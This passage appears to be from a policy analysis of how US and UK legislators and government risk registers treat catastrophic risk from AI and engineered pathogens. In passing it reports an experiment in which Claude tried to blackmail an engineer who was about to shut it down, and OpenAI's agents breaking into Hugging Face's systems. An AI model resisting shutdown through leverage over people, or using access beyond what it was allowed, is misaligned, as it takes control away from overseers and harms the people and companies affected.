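Republicans raised similar fears. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him not to worry, because American companies study such behaviour and publish the results. Dunn answered, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that conducts its own research and writes its own rules. A witness said the danger starts when AI builds its own successors, and Moran agreed that this was a critical red line.

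These four were among the 14 members who spoke, and all four also talked about China. Krishnamoorthi moved straight from the film's rogue machines to China's push for AGI. Moran ended by saying that America had to win the race. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had scared many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark replied that safety features help to sell cars and would help to sell AI, and Johnson said he wanted to believe that.

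The committee exists to examine competition with China, so its hearings probably exaggerate how much the subject dominates members' thinking about AI. In the exchange, Clark argued that American companies can manage a model's bad behaviour at home but not in China. A legislator who accepts this might support faster American development because they think advanced AI is dangerous. How often a member mentions the race with China is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is.

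The hearing also shows that the January count was incomplete. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for urgency like that of the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He evidently thought that AI far beyond human ability was possible, but the count does not include him among the members who take AGI seriously.

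### The reaction to a resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone by about 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, then called for urgent action.

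Proposals from members of Congress varied widely. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, lists several from a single day. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a regulatory agency like those for aircraft and nuclear energy. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called for urgent talks with China on testing and safeguards. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited colleagues to a private briefing and supported a ban on superintelligence.

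Coxon offered little new technical evidence. In June 2025, witnesses had already told the House committee that people might lose control of superintelligent AI and that very powerful systems could arrive by late 2026. But Coxon was an insider, and in September he gave up his equity to say something similar. A legislator who had suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity could reasonably have taken that as a sign that their staff were sincere. Sincere staff can still be wrong, though, and legislators who had never doubted their sincerity had much less reason to change their minds.

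The resignation also came weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the attack in the same week. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the alarm came from the resignation and how much from the hack, which was much better evidence of what AI agents can do.

Some members had also started work before the resignation or the wider panic. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. That month, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. A count of speeches would probably have missed most of this work, because legislators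 can draft a bill for months without saying much about it.

Legislators calling for action soon ran short of time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people familiar with the talks saw the Klobuchar bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Five days later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes another idea under discussion, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But by 16 September, the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing*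 (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Its Republican leaders planned to use some of that time for a data centre bill, and Solender found no sign that they saw AI safety as pressing. They may have thought the warnings were overblown, or that four days were too few to write a sensible law. The headline of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the position a week after Coxon's post, and the article adds that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

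### President Trump

Trump has stated his view more plainly than almost any member of Congress. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He worried instead about losing the AI race, in which he thought America led China by about a year.

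Trump's language then became stronger. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that, in a phone call Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took on stage at a conference, Trump said that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that critics of AI were helping people who did not want the technology to succeed, possibly including China. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports him saying that the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal his campaign against the warnings had become by the middle of the month.

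After his party lost both houses of Congress in November, he sounded more flexible. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as the rules did not leave America far behind China. According to SMARTmania's *Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, a Czech account of the interview, he also said the danger was much less real than people in the field claim.

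Trump told a story as evidence that the government could handle AI risk. Officials had supposedly warned the head of a large AI company to prepare for prison, and the man had then changed everything. Trump did not name him, and nobody has publicly confirmed the story. It suggests that Trump thinks of AI risk mainly as wrongdoing by individuals. The threat of prison might deter an executive, but it would not stop an AI system that its operators could no longer control.

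At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required careful management, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. That article reports that he opposed strict regulation in general, while Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on a South Korean news agency, says he opposed regulation by global bodies. In both accounts, he rejected anything that would hold the technology back.

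Trump's statements are the clearest public evidence that a national leader puts the risk of extinction very low, but they are hard to compare with the forecasts because a person can have "no concerns" about something they think is possible. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260, and many people would not worry about a chance that small. A president would find it harder to dismiss, since 0.38% of the world's population is about 30 million people. Trump's remark that the danger is less real than experts claim is as consistent with an estimate of 1% as with one of zero. Calling the danger a hoax goes further, because it implies that the people who warn about AI are dishonest.

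He also had reasons to sound confident whatever he believed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market and vital for global competition. A president who said that AI might kill everyone could frighten investors and would find it harder to justify opposing strict rules. However, he said much the same to reporters in Texas, technologists in Los Angeles and foreign leaders in China. His willingness to accept guardrails changed after the elections, but he still rated the risk as low and focused on China. That consistency makes it more likely that he means what he says.

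Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. Researchers usually reserve that term for the kind of AI they fear most. The change will make official statements about the most extreme risks harder to count. Anyone who searches later government documents for the term will find many passages about ordinary chatbots, and could easily mistake them for a sudden official interest in those risks.

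### After the elections

The September alarm had not faded by the winter, which suggests it was more than a reaction to the news. In early December, Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI development should be considered a national emergency. AP reports that members were circulating several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan. The ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent testing and a requirement that some companies keep the ability to shut their systems down.

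Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to advise Congress after AI incidents. Its leaders are two Democrats and Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about self-improving AI in 2025. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting a bill to add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

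Moran's record shows why it helps to follow individuals over time as well as count legislators. In June 2025 he worried about AI writing its own rules and wanted America to win the race. In September 2026, when many colleagues were demanding urgent action, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. By then he had introduced a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems. His bill and his role in the caucus suggest that his views had changed little, although his September post, read alone, might give the impression that he had become less worried.

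The caucus began with a little over two dozen members, while Amram gave 120 members of the incoming House an A or a B. The caucus is new and will probably grow, but joining a group takes more effort than posting a statement, so the smaller number may better indicate how many members treat the subject as a priority.

Much of the argument that winter was about which congressional committees would handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate committee devoted to AI, and Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, who was about to become chairman of the finance committee, wanted to see the details first. The Texas Republican Ted Cruz, whose committee would lose influence, said that moving the issue elsewhere made no sense. In the House, some incoming committee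 leaders lobbied against a separate panel. Members who defended their committee's role may still have considered the danger serious.

On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Amram had given Van Hollen an A and Schumer a B. Senators choose a leader for many reasons unrelated to AI, so the vote is hardly evidence that Democrats prefer the less worried candidate.

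Public pressure on Congress was strong, but much of it had little to do with catastrophe. In one exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Politicians who promise to be tough on AI may well mean that they will address electricity bills. The White House's framework for legislation, published in March, asked Congress to deal with child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, none of which is a catastrophic risk.

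### Engineered pathogens

All three counts give headline results for AI alone, so they don't measure how much attention legislators pay to engineered pathogens. The transcript of the June 2025 hearing gives one small indication, in that none of the 14 members who spoke asked about the biological threats two witnesses raised. Clark told the committee that as AI systems get better at science, they also get better at its dangerous parts, such as biological weapons, and another witness warned of incurable "super viruses".

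Some AI proposals do cover biology. The bill that Klobuchar discussed with Cruz and Thune in September would address nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible and require developers to test their models with government experts. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. Of the 21 members on the January list, he is the only one whose quotation there mentions disease.

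Legislators who discuss biological risk in this way may be treating it mainly as an AI problem, which would leave out much of what worries biosecurity experts, including accidents in ordinary laboratories and attacks by trained scientists who need no help from a chatbot. Most speeches about pandemics would probably be about Covid-19 or influenza, so counting them would not measure concern about these risks either. A useful count would separate natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks and record whether the legislator thought AI affected the risk.

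### A bill in the British Parliament

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that it would ban developing AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or circumvent human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, presumably because a British one would achieve little if developers carried on elsewhere.

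Sobel told the House of Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He said such a system would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure. He also said AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, and he asked for a ban only on superintelligence.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, so the text is better evidence of the group's views than of Parliament's. But Sobel had to defend the idea in front of colleagues, which takes more conviction than signing ControlAI's public statement, as many parliamentarians have done. His speech also addresses loss of control much more directly than the statement does. He introduced the bill as a private member's bill. These very rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time, so an MP can propose prison sentences in one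 with little chance that they will ever be enforced.

Rivalry with China may also distort politicians' public statements less in Britain than in the United States, where a member of Congress who supports a ban has to explain why the country should give up its lead. For the same reason, findings about Congress are a poor guide to what legislators in Canada, Japan, Australia or the European Union think, even where they worry about the same technology.

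### Party, audience and silence

Politicians' staff sometimes try to change how others describe their bosses. When Mathur emailed members of Congress in early 2026, she soon received anxious calls and messages from Democratic offices that objected to the label "critical". She had initially put about a dozen more Democrats in that category. Without the changes, it would have included almost 70% of the Democrats she classified, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. Only one Republican office asked for a correction, saying that its member was *very* positive.

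Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned at a roundtable that the country might face "a revolution on our hands" if it did not prepare for AI. After Mathur wrote to him, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned safety concerns and the effects on workers, and she moved him to the mixed category. Min may hold both views, since AI could bring great benefits and great upheaval, but his roundtable remarks and his statement would probably have earned him different grades. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending obviously affects members of Congress.

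A few months later, many Democrats were competing to propose the strictest rules, while some Republicans faced a different pressure. Cruz said on television that the danger was "scary stuff" and supported work on the Klobuchar bill. In the same period, he and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz could consistently believe that AI is dangerous and that Coxon had political motives, but Republican voters who saw only the posts might well have concluded that the whole warning was a Democratic campaign.

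Party loyalty does not fully explain the grades Amram gave House members. Even if all 120 who got an A or a B were Democrats, more than half of the incoming House Democrats would still have neither grade.

Some of those who keep quiet disagree with the warnings. A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, because its members could learn about the subject so that other offices wouldn't have to. A count of members who back new institutions for AI safety would therefore include this lawmaker, even though they disagree with the warnings.

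Public statements probably understated politicians' concern about an AI catastrophe before 2026, because those who voiced it risked looking like cranks. They may have overstated concern among Democrats in autumn 2026, since by September Democrats who doubted the danger had reason to stay quiet. If so, private opinion changed less than the public record suggests.

Politicians' public statements are hard to interpret because they almost never put a number on the risk. Company insiders sometimes do. Hubinger said more than 10%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, is a partial exception among politicians. He has said that Congress can't ignore the possibility that AI ends humanity even if the chance is only one in a thousand. He offered that number as an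 illustration, not an estimate, but it is about a quarter of the superforecasters' figure. A legislator could therefore sound as alarmed as Beyer and still put the risk lower than some of the least worried forecasters do.

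## How governments' own risk assessments rate AI and biological threats

Several governments keep a national risk register, which lists possible emergencies and rates the likelihood and impact of each. Britain has published one since 2008, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. Officials rate a new pandemic as one of the gravest dangers the country faces. They do not rate AI, which they cover in a separate document that has no scores.

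### How a danger gets its score

For each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the responsible department or other public body starts its assessment by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that officials still find plausible after discarding the very unlikely ones. In the pandemic scenario, for example, up to half of the population falls ill.

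Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They can use data and models to estimate the chance of a flood, but for an attack they weigh the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. They then place the estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. The top band starts at only 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely.

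Officials then score the impact across seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the disruption of essential services, and combine these into an overall score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They count mainly the harm within Britain, even if the event happens abroad. After experts from inside and outside government have challenged the assumptions, officials plot the two scores on a grid.

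This method leaves out much of what worries people who study global catastrophes. Officials discard the most extreme scenarios, and deaths in other countries hardly affect the score. An official might believe that an engineered pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity and still follow the rules by entering a much milder scenario.

The two time periods also make the grid hard to read. An attack with a 4% chance over two years and a flood with a 10% chance over five are about equally likely in any given year, but the flood gets the higher likelihood score.

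### Pandemics

In the 2026 register, the UK government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. That range is equivalent to one such pandemic roughly every 17 to 100 years.

The UK Health Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the public from infectious disease, describes a possible influenza pandemic in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026). In this scenario, 33.5 million people fall ill over two years, and 4% of them, or about 1.3 million, need hospital care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion.

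The register's pandemic rating does not seem too low. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past 100 years, and Covid-19 brings the total to five. If pandemics continue at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is a little over 20%. Several of the five were much milder than the register's scenario, so the chance of a pandemic that severe should be lower.

The health agency may rate the risk even higher. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%. The difference may come partly from the scenarios, since the agency's coronavirus scenario closely resembles Covid-19, with 100,000 deaths in the first year. The difference could also be tiny, because estimates of 24% and 26% fall in different bands.

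All of these figures mainly concern naturally occurring disease. The descriptions of UKHSA's 22 risks mention migration, travel, contaminated food and falling vaccination rates, but not laboratory accidents or deliberate releases. The agency also declined to score "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects Disease X to closely resemble one of the scenarios it did score, which is a reasonable assumption for a natural virus but less so for one designed to be more dangerous.

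### Biological attacks and laboratory accidents

The UK government groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and divides them by scale. On its 2025 risk grid, it rated the larger attacks as catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic. It rated the impact of medium-scale attacks as moderate and that of smaller ones as limited, and gave each a 5–25% chance over two years.

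Each of these ratings averages several secret scenarios, which the government groups to protect sensitive information, so readers can't tell how likely officials think a biological attack is. The 5–25% likelihood for smaller attacks could mostly reflect chemical poisonings, with attacks using contagious agents rated much less likely.

The accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory has its own entry. In 2025 officials gave it less than a 0.2% chance over five years and rated its impact as limited, which for deaths alone would mean between nine and 40. The biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey seem far more worried. They put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years.

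But the experts were considering accidents and attacks anywhere in the world. If a virus escaped from a laboratory abroad and spread to Britain, the consequences would fall under the register's pandemic entry, which has a likelihood of at least 5%. Both sets of figures could be right. The register has no separate figure for an engineered pandemic, so we can't tell from it whether the government underestimates the risk of one.

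### Why AI has no score

The register covers only "acute" risks, meaning events that call for an emergency response. The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The 2025 edition mentions that AI could spread misinformation or, if Britain handles it badly, make the economy less competitive. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported the same two examples from the 2023 edition. Both examples were far milder than the dangers researchers were warning about.

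The UK government now assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from climate change to dependence on global supply chains. They include the use and capability of AI, which takes up four pages, and the expansion of engineering biology, the design of new organisms and biological parts. Officials used methods for thinking through possible futures instead of the usual estimates of probability and impact, which they judged less suited to lasting problems that affect many systems at once.

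That seems sensible for a gradual loss of control, because nobody could say what day the emergency began. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the break-in has a date, much like the cyber attacks that officials do score.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next national risk register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) said that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood for these scenarios and did not promise to add them to the national register.

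The UK government still classed AI as a chronic risk in the new edition, published five months later, but said more about its part in emergencies. It warns that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to launch them. Departments must also show how AI and other chronic risks worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. The scores for other risks may therefore already include some of the danger from AI, though readers cannot separate it out.

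Cyber attacks do not score very high. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the 2026 edition adds entries for attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Each has a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths. A general digital outage can reach the catastrophic level, but that entry covers accidental failures like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

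British officials have sounded more worried when they did not have to rate risks on a grid. An earlier UK government assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, described the combined risk as significant and regulation around the world as incomplete and very probably failing to anticipate future developments.

The table brings the ratings together, along with the American and New Zealand assessments discussed below. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

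| Assessment and edition | Danger | Horizon | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, July 2026 | Pandemic from an unknown pathogen | 5 years | 5–25% | Catastrophic |
| UK register, July 2026 | Cyber attack on data centres | 2 years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| UK register, January 2025 | Larger CBRN attack | 2 years | Lower than a pandemic | Catastrophic |
| UK register, January 2025 | Medium-scale CBRN attack | 2 years | 5–25% | Moderate |
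| UK register, January 2025 | Smaller CBRN attack | 2 years | 5–25% | Limited |
| UK register, January 2025 | Laboratory release of a pathogen | 5 years | Below 0.2% | Limited |
| UKHSA, June 2026 | Influenza or coronavirus pandemic | 5 years | Above 25%, according to GB News | Among the highest of 22 risks |
| UK chronic risks, July 2025 | AI; engineering biology | Medium to long term | No score | No score |
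| US intelligence, March 2026 | AI, among other threats | No single horizon | Described in words | Described in words |
| New Zealand register, as of 2021 | About 42 risks | Secret | Secret | Secret |

### Two thousand deaths and six million

The top band for impact has no upper limit. In its 2025 register, the UK government scores up to eight deaths as 1, up to 40 as 2, up to 200 as 3, up to 1,000 as 4, and anything above that as 5. Each limit is about five times the one before.

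A disaster in Britain that killed 2,000 people would score 5 for deaths. So would one that killed 100,000, like the health agency's coronavirus scenario, or one that killed 6.7 million, a tenth of the population. The right-hand column of the next table shows the scores all three would get if the bands kept growing fivefold.

| Deaths in Britain | Score for deaths | Score if the scale continued |
|---|---|---|
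| 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 6.7 million | 5 | 10 |

The limit can reverse priorities. Suppose the smallest of these disasters has a 10% chance of happening and the largest has a 0.1% chance. Both score 5 for impact, but the smaller one scores 4 for likelihood and the larger one scores 1, so the smaller one looks much more serious on the grid. Yet multiplying deaths by probability gives 200 expected deaths for the smaller disaster and 6,700 for the larger.

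UKHSA's top band for deaths starts higher, at 5,001, but its coronavirus scenario has about 20 times that many. The agency averages the scores for different kinds of harm. Once a scenario scores the maximum of 5 for deaths, killing a thousand times as many people would not change that score, so it could raise the average only through the scores for other harms.

The likelihood scale has a similar problem at its low end, where chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion fall into the same band. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at one in thirty over a century, which is about 0.07% in two years if the risk is spread evenly. An official who fully agreed with Ord would have to put that catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band and give it the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 2,000 people. A low position on the grid is therefore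 not evidence that the official underestimates the danger.

### New Zealand's secret register

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that New Zealand's arrangements leave out the largest risks. Matt Boyd runs a research firm that studies catastrophic risk, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health. They paid for the work themselves.

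New Zealand has a national risk register, which apparently covers the worst credible version of 42 risks. But the government had kept it secret, so Boyd and Wilson judged the country's approach from other documents. The 2019 national disaster strategy dealt mostly with natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, and did not mention global catastrophic risk. A 2021 report on national risk, co-written by a former chief science adviser to the government, left out nuclear war, synthetic biology and AI that does not share human aims. Boyd and Wilson regard these as the greatest threats.

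That ranking relies on Ord's estimates. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' much lower estimates might think an earthquake deserves more of a small country's attention. The evidence of omission also covers only what New Zealand had published. The secret register has a section on biological hazards, which might well include engineered pathogens.

One entry became partly public after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, when officials gave a journalist a summary of the entry on terrorism, with the threat rated "very high". Boyd and Wilson could not find out what the rating had been before the attack. Because of this secrecy, no one outside the government can tell whether officials had underestimated the danger or had seen it but failed to stop the attack, and these failures would need quite different remedies.

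Boyd and Wilson also criticize registers in general. The ratings usually rely on historical data, which is little help in assessing technologies that have never caused a disaster, and they can look more precise than the evidence justifies. They suspect that registers omit almost all of the risk, because the distribution of harm has a "fat tail", meaning that very rare events do so much damage that they account for most of the expected harm. In the example above, the disaster with a 0.1% chance accounts for 97% of the expected deaths from the two.

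The article noted that the UK risk register of the time mentioned AI once, in passing. By 2026, the UK's analysis of chronic risks had an entry on AI and the science department had a separate register for it, so officials clearly pay it more attention now. The article appeared before the release of ChatGPT, and its criticism of how New Zealand treats AI may be equally out of date.

### American assessments

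The 2022 American law on global catastrophic risk requires an assessment with expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, six times the longer period used in the UK register. According to a summary by PRIA, a policy website, the assessment must cover nuclear war and severe pandemics, both natural and engineered. The law also requires an emergency plan for catastrophic incidents.

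The Department of Homeland Security assigned its assessment to a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organization. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers six hazards: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and AI. Rather than score scenarios on a grid, the researchers reviewed existing studies to establish what is known about how likely each hazard is, what its consequences would be and whether the risk will change over the next decade.

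RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing. It treated natural and engineered pandemics as a single hazard. It said AI could damage governments, economies and infrastructure, and could cause people to lose power over their own affairs.

The American study lists AI alongside nuclear war as a possible cause of global catastrophe, while the British register does not include AI on its grid. This is weak evidence that American officials are more worried, because the two documents differ in scope. Congress told the department to assess worldwide harm over decades and to include emerging technologies, whereas the British register covers domestic emergencies in the next few years. An American study with that narrower scope would probably have given AI less space too.

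American intelligence agencies also publish an annual threat assessment, most recently in March 2026. Duley, in *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, notes that it discusses AI and quantum computing, as well as foreign hackers who could plant themselves in American infrastructure ahead of an attack. The agencies mainly study foreign governments and armed groups, so they are well placed to warn that a rival might use AI to build a weapon, but less suited to warn that an American company's system might escape its operators. Someone who read this document alone could easily conclude that the government worries only about misuse of AI.

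### What registers are for

The best defence of the registers is that critics ask too much of them. The UK government wrote its 2025 register for emergency planners, and states that the register doesn't try to capture every risk. It chooses scenarios with consequences common to many disasters, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so that planners can prepare for those consequences whatever the cause. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in an earlier edition on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, explains that ordinary emergency crews give lifesaving help until specialists arrive.

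For this purpose, an open-ended top band is less of a flaw. A county with 500 intensive care beds will run out of them whether a pandemic kills 100,000 people in the country or a million. Its planners need to know that hospitals could be overwhelmed, and they can learn that from a score of 5. Spare hospital capacity and stockpiles would also help after an AI-assisted biological attack, even if nobody had scored the risk of one.

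These preparations help only after a disaster has begun. Screening orders for synthetic DNA or testing AI models before release could prevent one, but local emergency planners do neither. A government could therefore have an excellent register and still do little to prevent the worst disasters. The UK government also claims more for the 2026 register than this defence supports. Its guide tells readers that they can use the common scale to compare threats accurately and prioritize their actions. A treasury official following that advice would prioritize a likely disaster that would kill 2,000 people over an unlikely one that would kill millions.

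Defenders can also point out that the public sees only part of the work. The British register is the public version of a classified assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government mentions internal plans for each catastrophic risk. The analysis of chronic risks was classified in January 2025, and the government published it six months later. Officials may well have franker papers on AI and engineered pathogens than any they have published.

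However, the classified register probably shares some of the public edition's weaknesses. The Cabinet Office, which produces both, said in 2023 that the public edition now followed the classified one's structure, content and method. If so, ministers see more scenarios and more detail, but a score of 5 for deaths still starts just above 1,000. The science department's AI register may use a different scale. Its loss-of-control scenarios are the closest thing Britain has to an official estimate of that danger, but nobody outside government can see them or compare them with the experts' figures.

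## What governments spend and require

Governments keep many of their risk assessments secret, but they publish their laws and most of their budgets. Money spent on one danger can't go to another, and companies tend to resist new rules, so budgets and laws are better evidence of a government's priorities than the ratings in its risk assessments. They are weaker evidence of what officials believe, since a minister may fear a disaster but doubt that more money would prevent it.

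### Public bodies that test AI

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their developers release them. In October 2025, the British science department planned to reduce the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department said in a footnote that this would maintain the institute's current operations. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget and about a sixth of what the Met Office, the national weather service, would get.

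The government changed course a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, which would raise the planned total by half if the money covers the same four years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies also shut down websites because AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials are unlikely to have put the package together in two days, so the summer's security incidents probably had more influence.

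In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security in the UK Budget, but much of this pays for AI as a defensive tool. For example, £60 million will go to a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents to protect computer networks. The item most relevant to loss of control is £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, 2026). The same Budget gave the Army £400 million for drone technology.

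The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which received $1.85 billion in all, as members of the House noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Congress also gave NIST $45 million for other AI research and measurement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*.

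Some lawmakers want to spend much more. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks the centre will need about $100 million. He proposed the higher figure in an amendment but withdrew it because he didn't think anyone could yet know what CAISI would need. A separate draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Even if Congress passed either bill, CAISI might not get the money, because Congress authorizes spending in one law and provides the funds in another.

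Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). It relied on a stopgap law that kept spending on military construction, for example, largely at its 2026 level until 11 December. Under such a law, an agency's budget stays roughly the same even if legislators' opinions change.

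*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a bill the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 16 November, includes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which tries to keep advanced technology away from foreign adversaries. That is about 41 times CAISI's 2026 budget, and it fits the emphasis on China in legislators' speeches. But the bureau does far more than deal with AI, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority.

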